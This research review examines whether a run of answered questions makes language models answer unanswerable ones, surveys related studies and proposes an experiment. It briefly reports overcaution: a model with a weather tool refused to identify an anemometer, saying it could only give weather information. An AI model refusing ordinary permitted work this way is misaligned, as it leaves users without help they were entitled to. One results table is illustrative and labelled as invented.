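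*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar comparison with 48 tasks per model. In 34 cases a model succeeded only with a fresh prompt that left out its own replies, and in five cases only with the full dialogue. One of the models, Mistral-7B, tended to keep asking for more information at the last turn when the prompt included its earlier replies, but answered when they were left out. Here the earlier behaviour carried over as a tendency not to answer, and in an honesty test a run of unanswerable items might similarly make such a model decline an answerable one.

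Earlier replies can also reduce abstention. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models a hint about the answer in several forms, one of which was a confident earlier reply from the assistant. When the evidence from the search was neutral, this reply lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points and gpt-oss's by 6.7. A third model, Nemotron, hardly ever abstained, whatever form the hint took.

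This result is in the direction that momentum predicts, and the effect on Gemma is large. But the hint concerned the question the model was about to answer, so the model already had a claim to repeat. After a run of questions about other subjects, it would have to make one up.

### One successful exchange before an easy question

In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single earlier exchange changes how readily a model answers. They asked six models 500 easy questions, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Without tools, the models answered 98.2% correctly. With a related tool that the question didn't require, such as one for looking up current populations, the figure fell to 63.5%.

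Some models seemed to treat the tool as a limit on what they were allowed to discuss. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a weather tool available and was asked to identify an anemometer, it replied that it could only provide weather information. This is over-abstention, since the model could identify the anemometer when it had no tools.

The researchers then asked the same questions after an exchange in which the model had used the tool for a suitable question. This moved answers in both directions. Of the 1,056 questions that the models had got right without the tool and wrong with it, 410 became right again. Of the 1,889 that had stayed right, 232 became wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 69.5%, but the models differed a lot:

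| Model | Correct with the tool available | Correct after an earlier tool exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% | 63.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 65.2% |

A lower answer threshold could explain the gains for Llama and Flash-Lite, but there are other possible explanations. Llama used the unnecessary tool less often after the earlier exchange, in 53% of cases instead of 76%, which probably prevented some errors. The exchange also showed the models what the tool was for, which may have helped them understand that the next question didn't need it.

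The study ran each question only once in each condition, so some of the 642 changes must be ordinary variation. Because all 500 questions were answerable, it can show a fall in over-abstention but not a rise in false answers.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The idea that a model's mistakes can build on each other goes back at least to Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. In one example, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9,677 is not prime and justified this by claiming that it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. In a new session, GPT-4 identified 87% of its false justifications as wrong, and ChatGPT identified 67%. The models evidently generated these claims to fit answers they had already given.

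Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar effect across turns rather than within a single reply. In each turn, the model looked up the number assigned to a word and added it to a running total. The researchers wrote the earlier answers themselves to control the share that were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of earlier errors rose. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost perfect.

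However, Qwen3 models with extended reasoning switched on showed no such effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, which may be why the errors didn't spread. If momentum works similarly, it could be weak or absent in models that reason before they answer.

Reasoning doesn't always protect a model, though. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before solving the problem themselves. On a set of hard competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 51.9% to 18.8%, while GPT-5's fell from 87.5% to 81.7%. Most of the models tested still did worse when the prompt stated that the solution was wrong. In a number puzzle, the models' new attempts were similar in structure to the wrong one. The earlier error concerned the same problem,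 so the models had more to copy than they would in a series of separate questions.

In the running-total experiment, a history of correct answers led to better answers than a history with errors, and Cheng and colleagues found that correct drafts generally helped. These results do not show how a run of correct answers affects a model's response to an unanswerable question, because neither study included questions that the model should have declined. The run should help the model recognise such a question if the model continues the quality of its earlier answers, but should make it produce another answer if it continues their form.

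*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested longer, more natural conversations, measuring false or unsupported claims over three turns about law, research, medicine and coding. These claims became more common in later turns on the tasks that required citations, but less common on the coding tasks. In a clear case of carryover, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later.

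Fan and colleagues suggest that the coding questions became narrower as the conversation went on, which gave the model fewer chances to make mistakes. A second language model wrote the follow-up questions after reading the conversation, so later questions always differed from earlier ones. As with QuAC, this mixes the effect of a question's position with the effect of its content.

The study also included 350 standalone short questions about obscure or invented subjects. Models were more likely to abstain on completely invented artworks and research papers than on real but obscure ones. The false-answer rate for invented items therefore starts lower and has more room to rise after a run of answers. A comparison of momentum on the two kinds of item would have to account for this.

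### A fixed question after answerable ones

One experiment comes very close to testing momentum directly. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model abstains on the same final question in conversations of one to nine turns. The earlier questions were all answerable in one version, all unanswerable in another, and a random mixture in a third. A one-turn conversation contains only the final question, so it works as a fresh context.

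The published results for this experiment are for GPT-4o mini. As the conversation got longer, the model became worse at abstaining if the earlier questions were answerable, but stayed about the same or improved slightly if they were unanswerable. The length of the conversation alone therefore can't explain the decline. In the terms used here, M was positive, which makes this the strongest evidence for answering momentum so far.

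The model also became worse at abstaining after a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. This suggests that the effect doesn't require an unbroken run of answers, and that randomizing question order within a shared context might not remove it.

This result may not generalise to other models or to tests without tools. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024 and did poorly even on the isolated questions of EHQ-3000. It could search for information in this experiment, so a series of answerable questions was probably also a series of successful searches. The model may have come to rely on whatever the next search returned, which couldn't happen in a test without tools.

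The experiment controlled which questions came first, but not how the model answered them. The model may have answered some incorrectly or declined some that were answerable, so the effect of a run of correct answers is still unmeasured. To measure it, a researcher would have to check or write the earlier answers, then compare the model's responses to the same unanswerable question with and without them. Asking an answerable final question after the same runs would show whether the model had become more willing to answer any question or worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

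## What inside a model could make one answer lead to another?

In the search experiment, GPT-4o mini became worse at abstaining after a series of answerable questions, but that result doesn't show why. The model might have copied the form of its earlier answers, inferred from them what kind of conversation it was in, or kept to something it had already said. Each of these mechanisms would change the false-answer rate differently as a run of answers gets longer.

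### Copying the form of earlier answers

Most language models contain *attention heads*, which determine how much each earlier token contributes to predicting the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a type called an *induction head*, which continues repeated patterns. It finds earlier occurrences of the current token and makes the tokens that followed them more likely to come next. If "B" followed "Answer:" earlier in the prompt, the head raises the probability of "B" after the next "Answer:".

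In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how strong this kind of copying can be. When they repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the prompt of a small LLaMA model, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Even when only two neighbouring tokens stayed the same across otherwise random sentences, the probability of the second token rose from about 0 to 0.4. Larger models showed stronger effects. Models probably learn this from their training text, since a word that has already appeared several times in a Wikipedia passage is more likely to appear again.

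Different quiz answers may begin the same way. After five replies that start with "The capital of", a model is more likely to start its next reply that way, even if the question is about an invented country. Once it has written "The capital of" and the country's name, a city is a more natural continuation than an admission of ignorance.

Yan and colleagues also tested which parts of solved examples keep a model to the expected answers. They masked the questions and options in the examples, leaving only the option letters and the word "Answer:", before giving LLaMA-65B multiple-choice questions. The model still put about as much probability on the letters A to D as it did with complete examples. Replacing the letters and "Answer:" with equivalents reduced this probability sharply. The researchers say the repeated format prevents replies such as "Oh, an interesting question. I hope I know the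 answer." This is close to a hedge, so a format that keeps answers in the expected form might also suppress abstention. However, these were 2023 models without chat training, and the effect could be much weaker in current ones.

Copying also occurs in longer conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that models rely too heavily on their past responses, so errors and stylistic features spread to later turns. This can happen even when the next question doesn't depend on the earlier ones. The study classified 36.4% of turns in real conversations as largely self-contained, and most test questions are also self-contained.

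*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined attention in models as they carried out tasks such as navigating a maze. Each token in a new response gave unusually high attention to tokens at about the same position in earlier responses, as we would expect if the model were using those responses as templates. As the context grew longer, the share of attention going to earlier responses rose, while the share going to the user's messages stayed fairly stable.

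Deleting the history often improved performance. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points over eight tasks with its full history and 68.9 when the software periodically deleted all but the latest turn. GPT-4o mini improved from 64.6 to 71.1. Deleting the history removes its content as well as its form, so the gains aren't all due to less copying.

A summary may not remove the tendency to answer, though. On a set of difficult research questions, agents answered before reaching the step limit 63.7% of the time when the software replaced their history with a summary, compared with 29.3% when it cleared the history without summarising it. Early answers were also less accurate with summaries, averaging 37.4 points compared with 56.0 without them. Keeping the six latest turns along with the summary lowered early answering to 30.8%. Wan and colleagues didn't test unanswerable questions, but these results weaken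 the earlier suggestion that momentum would fade when a summary replaces the transcript. A confident summary could encourage answering even after the pattern of questions and answers is gone.

### Inferring what kind of conversation this is

A model may also use earlier exchanges as evidence about how the assistant in this conversation behaves. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe this as updating a belief. Their formula uses log-odds, which for a probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)]. Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. After k examples of a behaviour, the log-odds that the model continues it are

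log-odds = b + γk^(1 − α)

Here b is the starting log-odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, a number between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less.

The researchers tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They gave it up to 128 earlier exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a narcissist or a psychopath would. The formula's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities on data not used to fit it. It also predicted the run length at which the persona became more likely than not,

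k* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1 − α)),

with a correlation of 0.97. These figures are for average behaviour, which the formula describes better than individual responses.

If the same formula governed answering, a model's behavior could change little after a short run and a great deal after a longer one. Suppose, for illustration, that the model answers an unanswerable item 2% of the time in a fresh context, with γ at 0.5 and α at 0.2.

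| Answered items before it (k) | Chance of answering the unanswerable item | M(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.03 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 32% | 0.30 |
| 20 | 83% | 0.81 |
| 40 | 99.7% | 0.98 |

The crossover comes at 13 items, far beyond the two answered examples in the radiology experiment.

The formula is harder to apply to momentum, however. In Bigelow and colleagues' main experiments, every example favoured the persona over the model's normal behaviour. An answer to an answerable question is much weaker evidence for a persona, because a careful assistant would usually answer it too.

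Suppose a model uses the earlier answers to infer which of two assistants is answering. One answers everything, and the other, more careful one answers 95% of answerable items and 20% of unanswerable ones. The model initially assigns a 10% probability to the assistant that answers everything, so its false-answer rate, the share of unanswerable items it answers, is 28%. Each answer to an answerable item multiplies the odds of that assistant by 1/0.95, or about 1.05. Ten such answers raise its probability from 10% to 16% and the false-answer rate from 28% to about 33%. A single invented answer to an unanswerable item multiplies the odds by 5, about as much as 31 answers to answerable items, and raises the false-answer rate from 28% to about 49%.

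If models infer the assistant's character like this, a run of correct answers should have a small effect and a false answer a much larger one. One declined question should be enough to show that the assistant doesn't answer everything. That prediction fits poorly with the GPT-4o mini experiment, where abstention also got worse after a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions, unless the model declined very few of them.

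A model could instead infer what the user is likely to ask, as in the earlier calculation with an invented country. Because this inference is about the questions, it should work even if the context contains them without any replies.

### Keeping to an earlier answer

The most detailed evidence on what happens inside a model comes from Armstrong's experiment with planted answers, published in November 2026. It covered 22 open models and 120 subjects, such as chess, tomatoes and politicians. Each subject had six yes-or-no questions, and pairing them in both orders gave 3,600 pairs. For example, a model might see "Is chess a sport?" with a planted answer and then answer "Is chess mainly a hobby?"

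Armstrong compared the log-odds of Yes on the second question after a planted Yes and after a planted No. The two conversations differed only in that token, so it must have caused any difference in the log-odds. Changing the token moved the probability of a second Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

The first answer often made the opposite answer to the second question more likely. In 15 of the 22 models, a first Yes made a second Yes more likely in fewer than half of the pairs. Some of these reversals make sense, since someone who has called a tomato a fruit has less reason to call it a vegetable. But the direction also depended on how the developers had trained the model. A first Yes made a second Yes more likely in 93% of pairs for the base version of Mistral 7B, and in 48% for the version trained to follow instructions.

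Even changing the system prompt, a general instruction placed before the conversation, could reverse the result. A first Yes made a second Yes more likely in 12% of pairs when the prompt told Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to answer as a member of the public taking a survey, and in 81% when it told the model to be a helpful assistant.

Although the effect varied, each model seems to store the earlier answer in a consistent way. Armstrong recorded each model's internal numbers after a planted Yes and after a planted No, then averaged the difference over many questions to get a "commitment direction". Removing this direction from a band of layers left at most 17% of the effect in every model, whereas removing a random direction left at least 75% in the instruction-trained models.

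The direction carries some of a model's general leaning towards yes or no, as well as a record of the previous answer. Removing it reversed at least a third of the answers that two Qwen3 models gave to questions asked alone, even after Armstrong adjusted the method to limit side effects.

The result makes it plausible that a model stores a compact record of an earlier response and uses it later. It is unknown whether the model also stores the fact that it answered instead of abstaining. Because abstaining was never an option, none of this shows that answering one question makes a model more likely to answer another. The same direction worked for foods, animals, activities and social groups, but Armstrong never tested whether an answer about chess affects one about tomatoes.

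*Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026), a study of longer tasks, also found signs of models keeping to what they had said. It measured how much attention a model gave to its earlier guesses and conclusions compared with the evidence the user supplied. It classified 324 of 537 examples as anchored to an earlier wrong answer and the other 213 as favouring the correct one. Again, the earlier statements and the final answer concerned the same task. If this mechanism caused momentum, the effect should be strongest when an unanswerable item follows answers about the same person or place, and close to zero after unrelated questions.

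### A simple model of repetition

The mathematics of repetition can be worked out without knowing its internal cause. In a model that Kang analyses, the second response copies the first with probability r, and otherwise the respondent answers as if the second question had come alone. Let p_first and p_second be the probabilities of answering each item in a fresh context. The probability of answering the second item is then

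r × p_first + (1 − r) × p_second,

so the first item shifts it by

r × (p_first − p_second).

Suppose a model answers an answerable item with probability 0.95 and an unanswerable one with probability 0.30, and r is 0.1. When the answerable item comes first, repetition raises the probability of answering the unanswerable one by 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.065, to 0.365, which increases false answers. In the reverse order, repetition lowers the probability of answering the answerable item by the same amount, to 0.885, which increases needless abstentions.

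The rise of 0.065 includes the 5% of cases in which the model declined the first item. M(1) counts only cases in which the model answered it, and equals 0.1 × (1 − 0.30) = 0.07.

Repetition also makes the model slightly worse at telling the two kinds of item apart, because a copied response doesn't depend on the question. After an answered item, the model answers 95.5% of answerable items and 37% of unanswerable ones. Its criterion c falls from −0.56 to −0.68 and its d′ from 2.17 to 2.03.

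This simple model roughly matches the direction of the GPT-4o mini results. With the same numbers, the false-answer rate rises by 0.065 after an answerable item and by about 0.033 after an item drawn from an even mixture. It doesn't change after an unanswerable item, because both items then have the same chance of being answered.

Copying only the latest response doesn't explain why the effect grew with the length of the conversation, because M would be the same after ten answers as after one. Explaining the growth requires an extra assumption, such as a separate chance of copying each earlier response. If each has a 10% chance, M rises from 0.07 after one answer to 0.29 after five and 0.46 after ten. M grows fastest at the start here, whereas in the belief example it grew slowly at first.

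### The order equality

Human order effects follow a pattern that simple repetition can also produce. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context effects produced by question orders reveal quantum nature of human judgments*, measured the share of people who answered yes to one question and no to the other when the two questions were asked in each order. The *order equality*, or QQ equality, holds when this share is the same in both orders. In the Clinton–Gore poll, the shares were 22.1% and 22.5%, even though the individual ratings moved by up to 8 points.

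The equality held closely across 72 datasets (70 national surveys and two experiments). If it holds exactly, any rise in "yes to A, no to B" comes with an equal fall in "no to A, yes to B", so the correlation between the two changes would be −1. Busemeyer and Wang (2015) report a correlation of −0.82 across the surveys. According to Inside Science, the equality failed in a survey that put a third question between the other two.

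Wang and colleagues had predicted the equality from a model that borrows the mathematics of quantum theory, in which answering one question changes the state of mind that produces the next answer. The theory doesn't require the brain to be a quantum computer. It also isn't the only possible explanation, because ordinary repetition satisfies the equality too. Under repetition, two responses can differ only if the second is fresh, so the probability that they differ is

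(1 − r) × [p_A(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_A)].

Swapping A and B doesn't change this. With the numbers above, the model answers exactly one of the two items 61.2% of the time in either order.

The simplest repetition model also predicts larger order effects when the two questions have very different rates of yes answers, but Kang notes that the human data show almost no such relationship, with a correlation of 0.04. The model can't explain contrast effects either, such as the lower support for abortion after a question about birth defects. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* defends a broader class of repetition models, which fit the data about as well as the quantum model. It also warns that pooling data from people who behave differently can lead researchers to reject such models by mistake.

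The equality can't identify the mechanism, but testing it could show whether answering carries over more than abstaining does. Suppose the model copies an answer 10% of the time but never copies an abstention. It then answers exactly one of the two items 61.4% of the time when the answerable item comes first, and 67.9% when the unanswerable one does, so the equality fails by 6.5 points. It would hold if the model copied answers and abstentions at the same rate.

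### When near-certain responses hide the effect

The equality may be hard to use with language models. In Kang's test of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, 13 of the 18 question pairs broke it by more than two percentage points. But nearly all the model's answers were close to certain, which Kang calls *saturation*, and many mechanisms can produce the same result when answers are saturated.

Kang labeled the answer options A and B. Swapping the letters also changed whether the equality held for 4 of the 13 pairs tested both ways.

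Saturation could also hide answering momentum. Suppose a run of answers adds 3 to the log-odds of answering. The model would then answer 95% of the time on an item that it answers half the time in a fresh context. On an item that starts at log-odds of −9, its chance of answering would rise from 0.01% to 0.25%. The internal change is the same size in both cases, but M is 0.45 for the first item and about 0.002 for the second. A tester who sampled 100 responses to the second item would probably see no change.

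Armstrong's use of log-odds avoids this problem, which matters because the models gave their standalone answer a probability of at least 99% in 23,050 of 34,200 cases. But many of the shifts measured this way would never change what a user sees. Log-odds are also harder to obtain for abstention than for a choice between Yes and No, because no single token represents all the ways a model can decline to answer.

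Items that a model almost always or almost never answers could still help distinguish copying from a shift in log-odds. Suppose a model almost never answers a particular unanswerable item when asked it alone. If the model copies its previous choice to answer or decline 10% of the time, it should answer that item about 10% of the time after answering another. If earlier answers instead add a fixed amount to the log-odds of answering, the answer rate for that item should hardly change, and the largest effects should appear on items the model is unsure whether to answer.

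The table compares what each mechanism predicts for a run of answered items. No study has tested these predictions on abstention. A model could use several of the mechanisms at once.

| Mechanism | As the run gets longer | Where M should be largest | What should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the form of answers | M rises, then levels off | Items worded like the earlier ones | Varied wording and answer formats |
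| Inferring what the user asks | M rises, with each question adding less | Invented subjects, not real but obscure facts | Earlier questions that clearly have no answer |
| Inferring how the assistant behaves | M rises slowly, with a jump after any invented answer | Items the model is unsure whether to answer | One declined item |
| Keeping to an earlier answer | Little change if the questions are unrelated | Items about the same subject as an earlier answer | A change of subject |
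| Copying only the latest response | M is the same after one answer as after ten | Items the model almost never answers alone | A declined item just before |

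## What experiment would settle whether answering momentum exists?

The experiment proposed below, which no one has run yet, extends the GPT-4o mini experiment in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. It removes the search tool and adds answerable final questions, control over the earlier replies, and a condition that fills the context with ordinary text.

### Choosing the target items

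A target is an item whose response counts towards the result. The tester needs about 500 unanswerable targets, each paired with a similar answerable one. OverSearchQA, the dataset from the GPT-4o mini study, contains 594 unanswerable questions and as many answerable ones with similar wording and length. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" is paired with a question about how many cubs a tiger has. Without search, the nine models in the study abstained on an average of 54.7% of the unanswerable questions, so their false-answer rates could rise or fall. Newer models may need harder questions.

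Some unanswerable questions become answerable over time. The researchers removed one that asked when a television character died, because the character was still alive and a later episode could have supplied an answer.

The tester should also be careful when choosing targets from a pilot run. Suppose the tester keeps only the questions that the model declined three times out of three. A question that the model answers 20% of the time has a 51% chance of passing this filter. In the main experiment the model would still answer it 20% of the time, which would look like a rise from 0% caused by the earlier questions. The tester can avoid this by measuring the fresh-context rate again after choosing the targets.

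### The conditions

The model receives every target question in each of the contexts below. The instructions are always the same and say that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply.

| What comes before the target | What the condition is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh context) | Baseline for M(k) |
| 1, 3 or 10 answerable questions, all answered | Total effect of a run of answers |
| Neutral text as long as each of those runs | Removes context length as an explanation |
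| 1, 3 or 10 unanswerable questions, all declined | Removes a uniform response format as an explanation |
| 10 answerable questions, all declined | Removes topic and the tester's apparent expectations as explanations |
| 5 answered and 5 declined questions, mixed | Shows whether the effect needs an unbroken run |

The neutral text could be a series of encyclopedia paragraphs, each followed by the reply "Received". This gives the model the same number of turns and tokens as the questions do. If the false-answer rate rises as much after the paragraphs as after the answered questions, context length is enough to explain the increase.

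In the runs of declined unanswerable questions, the replies are as short and uniform as in the answered runs. If a uniform format makes models answer, the false-answer rate should rise here too. If models instead copy the choice to answer or decline, the rate should fall.

The same ten answerable questions are declined in one run and answered in the other, so only the replies differ. The earlier questions should be unrelated to the target so that the model can't reuse a fact from one of them.

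Half of the mixed runs end with an answer and half with an abstention, to show whether the latest reply matters more than the overall mixture. The tester should send the requests for all conditions in random order so that a model update partway through doesn't affect one condition more than another.

### Who should write the earlier answers?

If the model answers the earlier questions itself, the experiment shows what would happen in a real test or chat, including the effects of its mistakes and hedges. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) suggests these effects could matter. When users revealed a task over several turns, models relied too much on their previous attempts and gave longer answers than when they got the whole task at once.

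The tester should keep every such run, even if the model declined one of the answerable questions. Discarding those runs would leave mostly the easiest questions, and the result would apply only to them.

Inserting fixed answers, by contrast, tests whether the presence of answers causes the model to answer again. The tester can put either a correct answer or "I don't know" after the same easy question, even though a model would rarely decline such a question by itself. But a fixed answer may not resemble anything the model would write. A good compromise is to collect the model's own answers in fresh contexts and insert the correct ones.

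The fixed version should be the main experiment, because momentum is a causal claim. If the false-answer rate rises with fixed answers but not in live conversations, the effect is real but may have little practical importance. If the rate rises only in live conversations, the model's errors or the growing length of its replies may be the cause.

### A comparison of continuous and reset conversations

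In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a very different behaviour. They interviewed ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini about their "earliest days", fears and failures, then counted how often the replies contained any of eleven themes, such as punishment, constraints and fear of replacement.

The researchers ran 100 sessions with the whole interview in one conversation and another 100 with each question in a new conversation. They also varied whether the interview was presented as therapy and whether the interviewer was warm or neutral, which made eight combinations with 25 sessions each.

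Resetting the conversation hardly changed the total number of themes (standardised difference 0.13, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). The first answers averaged 2.33 themes in both groups, as expected, since neither group had any conversation history at that point.

But over the first ten questions, the number of themes per answer rose by 0.044 per question in the continuous conversations and fell by 0.037 in the reset ones. Both used the same questions in the same order, so the fall in the reset conversations probably occurred because later questions drew out fewer themes. The conversation history therefore added about 0.081 themes per answer with each question, almost twice the rise in the continuous conversations alone. Later questions that happened to be easier to decline could partly hide answering momentum in the same way.

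The effect of history was clear only for Grok Fast. The confidence intervals for the other four products included zero.

One of the comparisons was less fair because its final question asked which themes had been repeated in "the earlier conversation", and the reset version had no earlier conversation. Replies contained about a quarter fewer themes after a reset, but the question made little sense there. Target questions in a momentum experiment have to make equal sense in every context.

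### Calculating the threshold and discrimination

Suppose the experiment has 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable targets. In fresh contexts, the model answers 360 of the answerable ones and 80 of the unanswerable ones, so H is 0.90 and F, the false-answer rate, is 0.20. On the bell curve, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84. Therefore

d′ = 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12

c = −½ [1.28 + (−0.84)] = −0.22

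The table shows invented results for four of the conditions.

| Context | Answerable targets answered | Unanswerable targets answered | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 90.0% | 20.0% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Neutral text, as long as ten exchanges | 89.0% | 21.0% | 2.03 | −0.21 |
| Ten answered questions | 94.5% | 30.0% | 2.12 | −0.54 |
| Ten declined unanswerable questions | 85.0% | 14.0% | 2.12 | 0.02 |

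After ten answered questions, the false-answer rate is 10 points higher than in a fresh context, so M(10) is 0.10. Neutral text raises the rate by 1 point, so the questions and answers account for the other 9. Discrimination is the same as in a fresh context but the criterion is lower, so the model has become more likely to answer any question.

If the model had instead answered only 85% of the answerable targets after the same run, M(10) would still be 0.10, but d′ would be 1.56 and c would be −0.26. The lower d′ would indicate weaker discrimination, which can be detected only by including answerable targets.

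Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion calculated from simple yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. The value of −0.54 can therefore be compared with the other rows here, which all use the same targets, but not with values from other benchmarks.

An experiment of this size should be able to detect such a shift. Liu and colleagues compared two generations of DeepSeek models on 526 shared runs and found that the criterion had moved 0.27 towards acting (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.41), while discrimination hardly changed.

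The formulas fail if a model answers all or none of the targets, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the number of answers and 1 to the number of targets before calculating each rate.

### How many items does the experiment need?

The model sees the same targets in every condition, so the useful information comes from targets where its response changes. Sinha and McDonald provide realistic numbers for such changes. When they added a declined example to the prompt, 73 false answers disappeared and 18 new ones appeared among 2,002 pairs of models and unanswerable questions.

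Let q be the share of pairs that changed and D the net change:

q = (73 + 18)/2,002 = 0.0455

D = (73 − 18)/2,002 = 0.0275

For an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the 5% significance level, the number of items required is

n = [1.96√q + 0.84√(q − D²)]² / D²

= [1.96 × 0.2132 + 0.84 × 0.2114]² / 0.000755

≈ 470

1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve positions for 5% significance and 80% power. This formula is for McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in one direction outnumber changes in the other. A more general formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives about 465.

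Each model therefore needs about 470 unanswerable targets, three times as many as the radiology study had. Pooling the models would reduce this number, but the average could then depend on one unusual model, as it did on Llama 4 Scout. Without Scout, the net reduction was 21 false answers among 1,848 pairs. Detecting an effect that small would take about 1,870 items, assuming all 18 new false answers came from the other models.

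A larger effect can be detected with fewer items. If a run of answers made a model switch from declining to answering on 15% of the unanswerable targets, and from answering to declining on 5%, M would be 0.10 and 155 items would be enough.

### Repeated responses

The radiology study ran most of its models at temperature zero, which reduces random variation. At ordinary settings, more responses would change by chance, so the tester should sample each target several times in each context. Miller's formula shows how much this helps:

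n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / D²

Here ω² is the variance of the true effect across items, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of a single response to an item in the two contexts, and K is the number of responses per item in each context. If D is 0.03, ω² is 0.02, and both σ² values are 0.08, the experiment needs about 1,570 items with one response each, 450 with five, or 310 with ten. Even with unlimited responses per item, it would need about 175 items, because repeating a question doesn't reduce the variation between items.

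*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also distinguishes variation in a model's responses from variation due to the choice of questions. Comparing responses to the same question can greatly reduce the variation due to question choice. When random variation in the responses is also low, this can reveal differences several times smaller than comparing responses to different questions would.

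Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the tester wants to study the model at that setting. Doing so can also hide momentum. If a run of answers raises the model's chance of answering a target question from 20% to 40%, the model would decline in both cases at temperature zero, because it always picks the likelier response.

With 500 pairs of targets, 12 contexts and five responses per target in each context, the experiment would need 60,000 responses per model. This is feasible, since Huang's study of yes-no bias used 1.35 million trials.

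### Related items

Some targets aren't independent of each other. Ten questions about the same invented country provide less information than ten about different countries, and targets that follow the same ten earlier questions may all be affected by any peculiarity of that run. Standard errors have to allow for this clustering.

Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. In results that Miller analysed from DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the standard error was 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points if the calculation allowed for clustering. Reducing the corrected standard error to 0.44 points would take about nine times as many questions.

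The radiology study had the same problem on a smaller scale, since its 154 unanswerable questions came from 57 reports. When Sinha and McDonald compared the false-answer rates of DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the adjusted p-value was 0.0002 if they treated the questions as independent and 0.011 if they grouped questions by report.

For groups of about equal size, clustering multiplies the required number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the group size and ρ is the correlation within groups. With 2.7 questions per group and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 470 items to 630. The tester can keep this increase small by using many subjects and drawing new earlier questions for each pair of targets. Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole groups, as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which keeps all paraphrases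 of a question together.

### Grading without knowing the condition

The *AbstentionBench* grading prompt gives the judge, a second language model, only the question and the reply. The same approach would work here, because a judge that can't see the earlier conversation usually can't tell which condition a reply came from. A few replies would reveal the condition, for example by mentioning "the previous country". The tester should flag these and check whether leaving them out changes the result.

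Judge models also mislabel some replies. In the study that introduced OverSearchQA, three judges agreed on 92.3% of abstention labels, on average, but the main judge agreed with a human on only 84 of 100 replies. In 10 of the 16 disagreements, the judge labeled the reply an abstention and the human did not.

If these errors are equally common in every condition, they make momentum look smaller. For example, if the judge mistakes 10% of answers for abstentions and 5% of abstentions for answers, a true M of 0.10 would appear as 0.085. Error rates that differ between conditions are a bigger problem, because they could create an effect that isn't there. A run of short answers might make the model's later abstentions shorter too, and the judge might miss more of them. People should therefore label a sample of replies from every condition, also without knowing which condition each reply came from.

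### Registering the analysis

Before collecting any data, the tester should publish the targets, prompts, model versions, sample size, rules for excluding replies, and main comparison. The best main comparison is the false-answer rate after ten answered questions minus the rate after neutral text of the same length. With this many conditions, some other comparison will probably look significant by chance. The *evalci* (2026) software library can correct for this across every comparison of models, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

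*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes two checks that would also be useful here. A null test compares two sets of responses collected under identical conditions, so the analysis should find no difference between them. A positive control uses a change with a known effect, such as the strict instruction that made Claude Opus 4.7 abstain more. If the analysis can't detect that change, its failure to find momentum is little evidence that momentum doesn't exist.

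The tester should also decide in advance how small a difference counts as no effect, because a non-significant result doesn't by itself show that there is no effect. For example, Khadangi and colleagues' overall comparison of continuous and reset conversations had a p-value of 0.36. Their further tests supported a standardised difference below 0.5 but could not establish that it was below 0.3.

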